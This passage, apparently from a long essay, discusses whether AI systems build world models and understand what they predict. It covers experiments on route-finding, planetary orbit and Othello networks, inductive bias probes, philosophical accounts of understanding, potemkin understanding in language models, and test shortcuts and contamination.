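The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. To fit the routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

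Finally, they sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. Without these detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its journeys. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, it completed 69%, and with a 10% chance, only 8%. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so if the test journeys were similar in length, a 1% chance per turn would put a detour in roughly a third of them. The network apparently failed on nearly every journey that included a detour, like the delivery robot that drives into a shut door.

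The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of its journeys when the researchers replaced half of its turns, even though it failed half of the same-corner tests and its map also contained impossible streets. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a network fragile, and the ability to tell corners apart matched the detour results better. Random walks cover more of the city than shortest routes do, but this network was also larger and saw 91 million routes instead of 2.9 million, so variety may not be the only reason it succeeded.

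The 1% threshold is open to criticism. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test based on adversarial sequences, partly to avoid relying on such sensitive settings. The detour results don't depend on the threshold, though, and have proved hard to improve. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest routes to predict up to eight turns ahead instead of one. They also penalised predicted internal states that differed from the ones the network later reached. With a 1% chance of detours, the share of completed journeys rose only from 69% to 73%, and the score for treating the same corner alike rose from 0.11 to 0.14.

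### Measuring what a network tends to learn

Detours change the conditions of a task the network has already learned, whereas *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how networks learn new tasks. To generalise from a few examples, a learner must favour some rules over others, and the rules it tends to favour are its inductive bias. A world model here is a way of sorting inputs into states. If a network has learned a certain world model, a little fine-tuning (further training) should lead it to rules that depend only on that model's states.

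Their test is called an "inductive bias probe", although it doesn't read a network's internal activity. For a world with a limited number of states, it has four steps:

1. The tester specifies the states that the network is supposed to have learned, such as the possible positions in a board game.
2. She invents a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. All inputs that lead to the same state get the same label.
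3. She fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples and records its answers for other inputs.
4. She repeats this with 100 invented tasks and compares the answers for many pairs of inputs.

The results give two scores:

R = P(same answer | same state)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R shows whether the network respects the states, and D shows whether it can tell them apart.

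Suppose a robot starts at the left end of a corridor with two positions. The histories "stay, stay" and "right, left" both leave it at the left end, while "right" and "stay, right" leave it at the right end. The tester tosses a coin to label each end, fine-tunes a learner on examples from both ends, and tests it on other histories.

| Learner | R | D |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
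| Uses the states | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner that uses the states always gives the same answer for histories that end in the same place. Its D is only 0.5 because two different places have the same label in half of the invented tasks, and it should then give the same answer for both. A learner that always gives the same answer gets the same R, and one that tosses a coin gets the same D, so the tester needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

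Planets can be in infinitely many states, so the test for them uses labels that vary smoothly with the state. It then checks whether a network's answers for two inputs are as similar as the answers of a learner with direct access to the states.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

For the planets, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet stays where it is.

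Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and its star, because these determine what happens next. After fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

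F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where G is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and *r* is the distance between them. When they gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, on five samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. A simple method that used the true states, and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases, led to Newton's law every time.

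Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns a formula even when no simple one fits well. The changing formulas are therefore better evidence that the network's predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five laws.

### A readable board and a bias towards legal moves

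The researchers also tested several kinds of network on two simpler worlds: a "lattice", in which an agent moves along a line of up to five positions, and Othello. After training on sequences of moves, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and over 99% of the time in Othello. The table shows the rescaled scores. Its LSTM and Mamba-2 networks process a sequence step by step, unlike a transformer.

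| Network | Lattice R | Lattice D | Othello R | Othello D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not trained on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

In Othello, learning to predict moves left the transformer's R about the same and lowered its D, but other results from the same study show that the transformer had still learned something useful about the board. When the researchers trained networks to report which player had more discs, the transformer already trained to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. It also did better on two other questions about the board. The inductive bias scores partly predicted which networks would do well on these questions, with correlations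 between 0.46 and 0.97.

The Othello scores also come from a narrow set of positions. In ordinary games, two sequences that lead to the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well by ignoring the order. To prevent this, the researchers tested the network on positions reached during 210 ten-move openings that all contained the same moves and led to the same board.

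To find out what the networks were using instead of the board, the researchers split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. The transformer's D was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allowed the same moves. Another network, fine-tuned to report the whole board, often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

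Yet linear probes can recover the state of almost every square from the activity of an Othello network. The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. Researchers train a probe on many positions to pick out the board and ignore everything else. Fine-tuning on 100 examples constrains a network much less. The network's activity may also reflect the legal moves and the order of earlier moves, and it can use whichever of these fits the examples. If two boards differ in one disc but allow the same moves, a probe can detect the difference, while the fine-tuned network may give both boards the same label.

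A probe's result also depends on how researchers label the discs. Linear probes failed, for example, when the labels were black and white. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two inputs lead to the same state, however the network represents that state.

A network that only has to predict a legal move may represent the whole board because a disc that doesn't affect the next move can matter several moves later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training doesn't reward it for preparing information for later predictions. The myopic network represented the board much less clearly, but it was also worse at predicting moves, so the difference could partly reflect less successful training.

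In the 2024 study, a network trained on random legal Othello games did well on both the same-board and different-board tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves. Together with the later results, this suggests that such networks use the board for the task they were trained on but don't readily use it to learn a new one. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, knowledge in the system is only partly available to it.

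### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the original network failed with orbits. It had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins. It had to learn during training that bins such as 3,000 and 3,001 were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of position from its codes for the bins had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

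Using fewer bins or more data gave a better spatial map. Using the actual coordinates removed the need to learn a map, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors grew as the network made new predictions from its earlier ones, until planets crashed into the sun or flew off into space, so they added random noise to the past positions during training. This made the network better at recovering from errors. With the right amount of noise, coordinates gave more accurate predictions than bins for every amount of data they tested.

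Learning to make smooth and stable predictions still didn't give the network a precise representation of force. When it could use 100 past positions, probes recovered forces from its activity with an R² of about 0.9, and the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. It seemed to predict orbits as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the planet's path and continuing along it. When it could use only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

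Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − (GM**r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³)Δ*t*²

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. A network given only two positions can't fit a curve to a long path, so it has to calculate something like this pull.

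The network with the long history made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one with the poorer representation of force.

These results explain the earlier failure more than they refute it. The original network still predicted orbits almost perfectly and generalised badly to forces, and Liu and colleagues confirm that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a Newtonian model. They also show that an ordinary transformer can learn a Newtonian model from orbits. Vafa and colleagues had not claimed otherwise, and they thought building suitable biases into such networks was a promising approach.

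Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not repeat the inductive bias test, so it is unknown whether their Newtonian network would learn to predict forces from a few examples. Their task was also easier because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, whereas the star's mass varied in the original data. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not how strongly the star pulls on it, so a network would need at least three to work out the mass.

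### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to test

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a network that fails afterwards may have lost knowledge it had before. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and found evidence of this. A linear probe on the unchanged network predicted forces in new systems with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear prediction from the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated at only 0.05 with the true values. Its activity also contained less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star.

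They attribute the loss partly to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every example had a star of the same mass. That criticism applies to the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't explain the strange formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. In the Othello tests, fine-tuning for 500 steps instead of 100 hardly changed the transformer's scores, although any damage might already have happened in the first 100.

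Fine-tuning can also make a network look more knowledgeable than it was. In simulations of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found that none of their networks predicted the explosion well, and probes for the explosion's energy never exceeded a correlation of about 0.2. After full fine-tuning, one network reached 0.71, evidently because it had learned about the energy from the new examples.

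A probe on an unchanged network is therefore better evidence of what the network contained before the test, while the inductive bias probe is better evidence of what happens when people adapt the network to a new task. If a network loses its information about distance as soon as it is trained to predict forces, the information was there but was of little use for learning this task.

### More than one correct set of states

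The tester has to supply the states, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For a star of known mass, the planet's ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel determine its velocity and the force on it. A network that uses these facts has the same information as one that uses positions and velocities. It might still do badly on a test based on linear functions of Newton's variables, because two states that are close in one description can be further apart in the other. The version for Othello and the lattice avoids this problem because it only checks whether two states are the same.

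*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides evidence that correct models can take many forms. Language models investigated simulated systems, such as two populations competing for hidden resources, and wrote programs to predict how each system behaves. Of the 230 programs that passed the final tests, 224 contained different terms from the program that generated the system, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. A tester who looked for the original variables would have wrongly rejected some of these programs.

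### Tests on larger models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on only one kind of data. The orbit network was far smaller than a modern language model, and its training data included no physics books. Poor transfer in such a network is weak evidence about a model trained on physics books.

Some older evidence comes from general language models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fully determined the answer. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both in only 21% of cases.

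In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 points on its path and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to work out the force at the other points, and most of their answers were poor. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were. Models like these can state Newton's law when asked, so the test shows that they didn't recognise where to use it.

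Ji and colleagues tested much newer models on 80 systems generated from random seeds, which the models could not have seen in training. Each model ran experiments within a limited budget and then proposed equations, while a separate program estimated the numbers in them. The final tests used starting conditions outside the usual range, new interventions and runs several times longer than normal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 systems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other models solved between 17 and 24. These scores measure how well a model can work out a new system, not whether it already has a world model of a familiar one.

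The failures again show why a good fit to known data is not enough. In one investigation, a DeepSeek model reduced the error on its own experiments by 76% between its first and final equations, but the final ones gave wildly wrong predictions when both populations started at higher levels. Ji and colleagues found that the models tended to choose revisions that fitted the existing data better over those that predicted better. In 55% of the failures, the models had collected enough data for the true equations to pass the tests, so the main difficulty was finding them.

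They also tested whether a correct model of one system helped with another that shared a mechanism. Models that started with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, while those without one succeeded in 5 of 64. In a control system that lacked the mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. The models had found some of the correct programs themselves, so part of the advantage may reflect the skill of the stronger models. But the gap was much smaller in the control system, which suggests most of the benefit came from knowing the mechanism. Even with a correct program, the models failed in almost two-thirds of their attempts at the related system.

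## Understanding as something more than knowledge

In experiments by Ji and colleagues, language models that already had a correct program for one system failed most attempts at a second system that shared a mechanism with the first. We might say that they knew the first system's equations without understanding them. Philosophers have tried to work out what someone who understands a subject has beyond true beliefs about it.

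### Three philosophical accounts

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that understanding a subject means grasping how the facts about it explain and support one another. Someone who memorised and believed every sentence in a history of the Comanche, but had no idea which events led to which, would know a lot of facts without understanding the history.

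The first delivery robot has no facts to connect, but the second does fairly well by this standard, since its detours show that it can trace how the best route depends on the doors. A person who understands the building, however, also sees that any two shut doors divide it because the rooms form a ring. The second robot could discover that they divide it by searching for routes with each of the six pairs of doors shut. But nobody gave it a routine for doing that, and it wouldn't learn from six failed searches that the ring shape is the reason.

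Kvanvig also thought that understanding can survive the kind of luck that destroys knowledge. If a reader's beliefs about the Comanche are true by accident, but she grasps how they fit together, he would say she still understands the history. By the same reasoning, the robot that copied its list from randomly hung signs would understand the building as well as any other robot with that list. The philosopher Stephen Grimm disagreed in 2006, arguing that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck undermines both. On his view, whether the robot understands the building depends on how it got its list.

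Alison Hills gave a more detailed test in "Understanding Why" (2016). Suppose a visitor hears from the engineer that a parcel came late because a door was shut. The visitor now knows why it was late, even if she has no idea how the rooms connect. To understand why something is so, according to Hills, a person must have the right beliefs about it and its cause, and must be able, in suitable circumstances, to:

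1. follow someone else's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. infer the result from the cause;
4. infer a similar result from a similar cause;
5. give the right cause when told the result;
6. give the right cause of a similar result.

The second robot has the third and fourth abilities. It can infer from the shut door between B and C that the route through B is closed, and it can do the same for any other door. It can't reason backwards, because its search starts from the doors and ends with a route. If someone told it only that the route through B was closed, it couldn't work out that the door from A to B or the one from B to C must be shut. It also can't talk, so it lacks the first two abilities. The first robot has none of the six.

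An engineer could easily make the second robot print "the door between B and C is shut" whenever it takes a detour. The robot would then give a correct explanation, although its grasp of the building would not have changed. Explanations alone are therefore weak evidence of understanding. Hills's list is demanding mainly because an agent must have several abilities at once and be able to use them in similar cases.

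Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account suits machines better because it doesn't require speech. On his account, a thinker understands something if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways to draw useful conclusions about the thing or handle it effectively. The context in which someone says that she understands determines which modifications matter and how useful the results must be.

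If we count the second robot's list as a mental representation, the robot meets Wilkenfeld's condition for a courier's purposes, because it can cross off a shut door or add a new one and so find better routes. It would not meet the condition for the purposes of an architect, who needs to know which walls hold up the roof. The first robot can't change its three stored movements. The robot with the table of 1,024 situations delivers parcels as well as the second robot, but no small change to its table would take account of a new door. Wilkenfeld's account therefore gives a reason to care about how a system stores its information as well as what it can do.

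### An engineering definition

Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues wanted a definition that engineers could apply to machines. In "About Understanding" (2016), they treat a phenomenon as a set of elements and the relations between them, such as cause and effect. An agent understands the phenomenon to the extent that its internal models cover those elements and relations completely and accurately. They propose testing this by whether the agent can predict the phenomenon, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it, and create or recreate it.

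Achieving goals is the plainest form of task competence. Prediction and recreation are task competences too, since an observer can compare a forecast with what happens or check whether a copy works like the original. Explanation also becomes a task once someone sets a standard for good answers, but that standard is harder to define, and an agent can meet it by repeating a memorised explanation. All four tests therefore measure competence, while the definition concerns the models behind it. Thórisson and colleagues treat success as evidence of understanding, and the more varied the tests, the better the evidence.

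The second robot could predict where an open door leads and reach any room. With a printer, it could also draw a plan of how the rooms connect, which would be a modest form of re-creation. The first robot achieves one goal and fails at everything else. The robot with the table can also reach any room, but it would need another program to turn its 1,024 instructions into a plan of the rooms.

### Whether competence can add up to understanding

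Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what he considered normal in nature. Natural selection produces wings and eyes with no designer who understands flight or optics, and termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one. Alan Turing showed that a machine could likewise do arithmetic without knowing what a number is. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argued that comprehension is built out of competences and comes in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that makes competence possible. On this view, the second robot understands its building a little and the first hardly at all, and once we have listed everything each robot can do, there is nothing more to find out about its understanding.

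John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of such competence is enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for responding to Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding, because a computer only manipulates symbols by rules. The main objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this assumes what he needs to prove,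 because the memorised program could understand things that the man running it doesn't.

The man who has memorised the rules could discuss a fire in his building in Chinese and still fail to leave. By the standards of Hills and Wilkenfeld, we could deny that he understands without mentioning consciousness, because he can't use the conversation for anything else. The second delivery robot differs in this respect, because its entry for a door changes where it drives. Searle also considered robots, and replied that camera signals would only be more symbols for the man in the room. If so, no behaviour could count as evidence that a computer understands, and experiments could not help to answer the question.

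In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) treats whether language models understand as a secondary question. People are answerable for their claims, which means that others can challenge the claims, demand reasons and hold the speaker to the consequences. Fenoglio argues that a language model is not answerable in this way, however capable it becomes, and that no test of its abilities could show otherwise. This may be a good account of who is responsible for what a chatbot writes, but it can't explain what one delivery robot has that the other lacks, because neither robot is answerable to anyone.

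### Three tiers of understanding in language models

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look for understanding in the internal workings of networks. Like Kvanvig, they assume that understanding consists in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a network connects.

The first tier is conceptual understanding, in which a network connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers found a pattern in its activity that became strong when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or was a picture of it. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical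 form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes, in addition to responding to the input.

On the second tier, a network connects concepts into facts about the world. Experiments that interfere with parts of language models suggest that certain layers add stored facts, so that activity representing the bridge triggers activity representing San Francisco. These facts stay fixed after training, whereas the Othello network updates its picture of the board after every move. Beckmann and Queloz also compare two versions of that network. In the version trained on random games, a predicted move depended only on the squares that made it legal. In the one trained on championship games, it also depended on distant squares, as an expert's choice of move does.

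Principled understanding, the third tier, means connecting many facts through one rule. The evidence comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and others trained on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

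The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as turns of a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it combines the two turns using the rule

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and the matching rule for sines. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The score is 1 when turning back by *c* leads exactly to the starting point. The number *k* says how many times each number's turn is multiplied. With *k* = 1, the correct answer barely beats its neighbours. With a larger *k*, neighbours score much lower, but some distant numbers score almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different values of *k*. Two circles, with *k* = 1 and *k* = 50, are enough to show why this helps with 55 + 71:

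| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 0.06 |
| 65 | −0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 22 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.87 |

With either circle alone, a wrong answer scores almost as high as the correct one, but that wrong answer scores low on the other circle. The number 22 still scores close to the correct answer, and adding more circles would lower its relative score.

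The researchers also disabled either this mechanism or everything except it at different points in training. The mechanism formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the network moved from a collection of facts to the principle that unifies them.

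The network does more than look up answers, because it has a rule that covers every case of one problem. But it stores the position of each number on each circle, and changing the modulus from 113 to 112 would move almost all of them, so the network can't adjust its rule without new training. A person who understands clock arithmetic can switch to a different clock at once, which is Hills's fourth ability and a small modification in Wilkenfeld's sense.

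Beckmann and Queloz draw a related distinction between "crystallized" understanding, formed during training, and "fluid" understanding of a new principle on the spot. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, as a test that is typically harder for language models than for people. That is no longer true of its first version, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% (ARC Prize Foundation, "Claude Opus 5," July 2026).

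Their other reservation has held up better. Large models use many mechanisms at once, some general and some crude. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with the results of separate mechanisms for the last digits to get 95. In tests of logic, researchers found a mechanism that processed the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements sounded could outweigh it. The model they tested was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than a valid one about apples being fruits. People also make this mistake, though Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding it. A correct answer from such a model might come from the general mechanism, the crude ones or both, so finding the general mechanism doesn't show that the model will rely on it next time.

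### Why tracking states may not be enough

Many AI researchers treat a world model as a sign of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system could track objects, their states and the rules by which they change, and still lack what people ordinarily mean by understanding. They object to using world models as the standard for understanding, though they don't deny that machines can understand. They support their objection with three cases.

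The first is a computer made of dominoes, which Douglas Hofstadter described in 2007. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can travel round loops and carry out a calculation. The machine tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input and tips the first, and if the machine finds a divisor, a certain row falls. If an observer asks why that row stays up, a system that tracks dominoes can only answer that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell, and it can only explain the neighbours in the same way. The better answer is that 641 is prime. That explanation also applies to any other prime and to any other machine that does the same calculation. The second delivery robot has a similar limit, since it can track every door without ever working out that the rooms form a ring.

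We can treat each line of a mathematical proof as a state and check that it follows from the lines before it. Henri Poincaré observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in that order before they say they understand. For example, Don Zagier's one-sentence proof, published in 1990, shows that any prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 4 + 9. The proof pairs up the members of a certain set in two ways. The first pairing leaves exactly one member unpaired, so the set has an odd number of members. The second must therefore leave a member unpaired too, and that member gives the two squares. Many mathematicians can check every step and still struggle to see why anyone would choose that set. To show that they understood the proof, they would have to pick out the key step, outline the strategy and explain why the steps were natural.

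Gupta and Pruthi's third case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump from an outer orbit to an inner one. A person could picture this without knowing that Bohr wanted to explain why heated elements give off light at a few sharp frequencies instead of a continuous range. The philosopher Karl Popper held that such a person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem. This is the least useful of the cases for judging agents, because understanding why a scientist proposed a theory differs from understanding atoms. A student who knew nothing of Bohr's reasons could still use his theory to predict the frequencies.

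One could reply to the domino example that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can contain anything, no failure would count against the world-model account, and the states would provide the explanation that the account was supposed to provide. This is a fair complaint about the general theory, but a claim about a particular network can still be tested. If researchers found activity that stood for "prime" and changed it, the network's predictions for the whole row of dominoes should change too. Edits to the Othello network's activity changed its predictions in this way. The argument is therefore convincing against models that track only visible objects, but less so against models that also represent the general facts behind them.

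### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A standard way to test whether a student understands a concept is to ask her to define it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a "keystone", are therefore enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

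They state the idea formally. Let *f* be one way of sorting examples into correct and incorrect uses of a concept, and *f*\* the right way. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every *f* that a human being might have,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in S implies *f* = *f*\*

and no smaller set would do. A language model might sort examples in ways that no human would, and then the guarantee disappears. The researchers say that a model has "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it gets every keystone question right but still has the concept wrong. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to complete a poem in it and, when asked, recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

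Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions in 94.2% of cases. The researchers then checked how often a model that had defined a concept correctly went wrong in using it:

- When the models had to say whether an example fitted the concept, the published failure rate was 55%. This figure is doubled so that guessing would score 100%, and the models actually got about 27.5% of the answers wrong.
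- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, they failed 40% of the time.
- When they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit, they also failed 40% of the time.

A second test measured how consistent each model's answers were. Each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later classified it as one or the other. On average, the two answers conflicted in about 11% of cases, with rates from 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A consistent but mistaken idea of a concept would not produce these conflicts, so they suggest that some errors had a different cause.

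When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers also had it write new questions on the same topic, answer them and grade the answers. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes earlier evidence of such a gap from a 2024 study, in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about text or images that AI had generated. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox because people need to understand something before they can write correctly about it.

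Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. They say people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but support this with selected examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also calls the doubled figures confusing and criticises the use of posts from a Reddit forum as test material for psychological biases. Its author still takes the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often.

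Some of the tasks also seem too hard or too vague to isolate understanding. In game theory, a model might have to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs, all different, so that a set number of outcomes were "Pareto optimal", meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who understands the idea could easily make a mistake. Two of the models failed every game theory task of this kind, yet they classified most ready-made examples correctly. For the biases, the right answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists on whether the writer of a post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of those classifications wrong but only 9% of those in game theory, where the answers can be calculated. Some of the errors on biases may reflect disagreement about the posts.

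All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about those of late 2026. Later studies address the broader claim that models go wrong in ways that people don't. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 language models to list properties of abstract concepts. They mentioned inner states such as feelings less often than people do, their lists resembled one another's far more than people's, and larger models were no closer to people. But the models did reasonably well when they rated concepts instead, so the difference may lie in what they tend to mention rather than in what they can recognise.

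*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that every model tested accepted 69 definitions that researchers had deliberately spoiled, usually by removing a necessary part. One definition of "conversational" no longer ruled out an exchange between two machines, which people would probably also find hard to spot. In 78 cases, both models designed to reason at length accepted a spoiled definition that a simpler model rejected, apparently because they knew the term well enough to fill the gap without noticing it. This is almost the reverse of a potemkin, because too much knowledge led to the wrong verdict.

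### Whether the same pattern counts against a person

A student who could define a haiku but couldn't write or recognise one would not convince a teacher that she understood haikus. Hills would agree, since stating an explanation is only one of the abilities on her list, and so would Ryle, whose bad chess player could recite every maxim. Being able to explain a concept but not use it therefore counts against a human's understanding as well as an artificial agent's, and for the same reason.

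Human knowledge is often divided between settings. In the early 1990s, the physicist Eric Mazur gave his Harvard students a test of simple questions about forces. One student asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught them or the way she usually thought about such things. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe inconsistent answers like these as ones that no human would give. Taken literally, their definition of a keystone would also mean that a person who passed one could never misjudge a single example, and hardly any exam could guarantee that.

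A correct definition may be weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person, even though the standard for understanding is the same. A person who can define a haiku has usually read a few, while a language model has read thousands of definitions and might produce one even if it handles the poems badly. To find out how much weaker the evidence is, researchers would have to ask people for the same definitions and give them the same tasks.

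## What test scores show about what a system knows

People who test an AI system usually want to learn more than its score. If it passes, they tend to conclude that it knows something, and if it fails, that it doesn't. Both conclusions can be wrong, as the first delivery robot and Tolman's unfed rats showed.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training task without tracking what makes them right. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could tell which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so it could do well just by recognising the institution.

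The network ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 82% of the time at a third. Guessing would give 50%. Ranking patients by institution alone would have given 86% on the original two.

Testing the network on more X-rays from the first two institutions would not have exposed the shortcut, because recognising the hospital works as well for new patients as for old ones. But the network had also learned something about pneumonia, since 82% is far better than guessing. A system can have some real knowledge and still appear to know much more than it does because it also uses a shortcut.

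### Contaminated test data

Contamination means that a system's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. The system may then recall an answer instead of working it out. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that had been online since 2021. Some models were up to 8 percentage points less accurate on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

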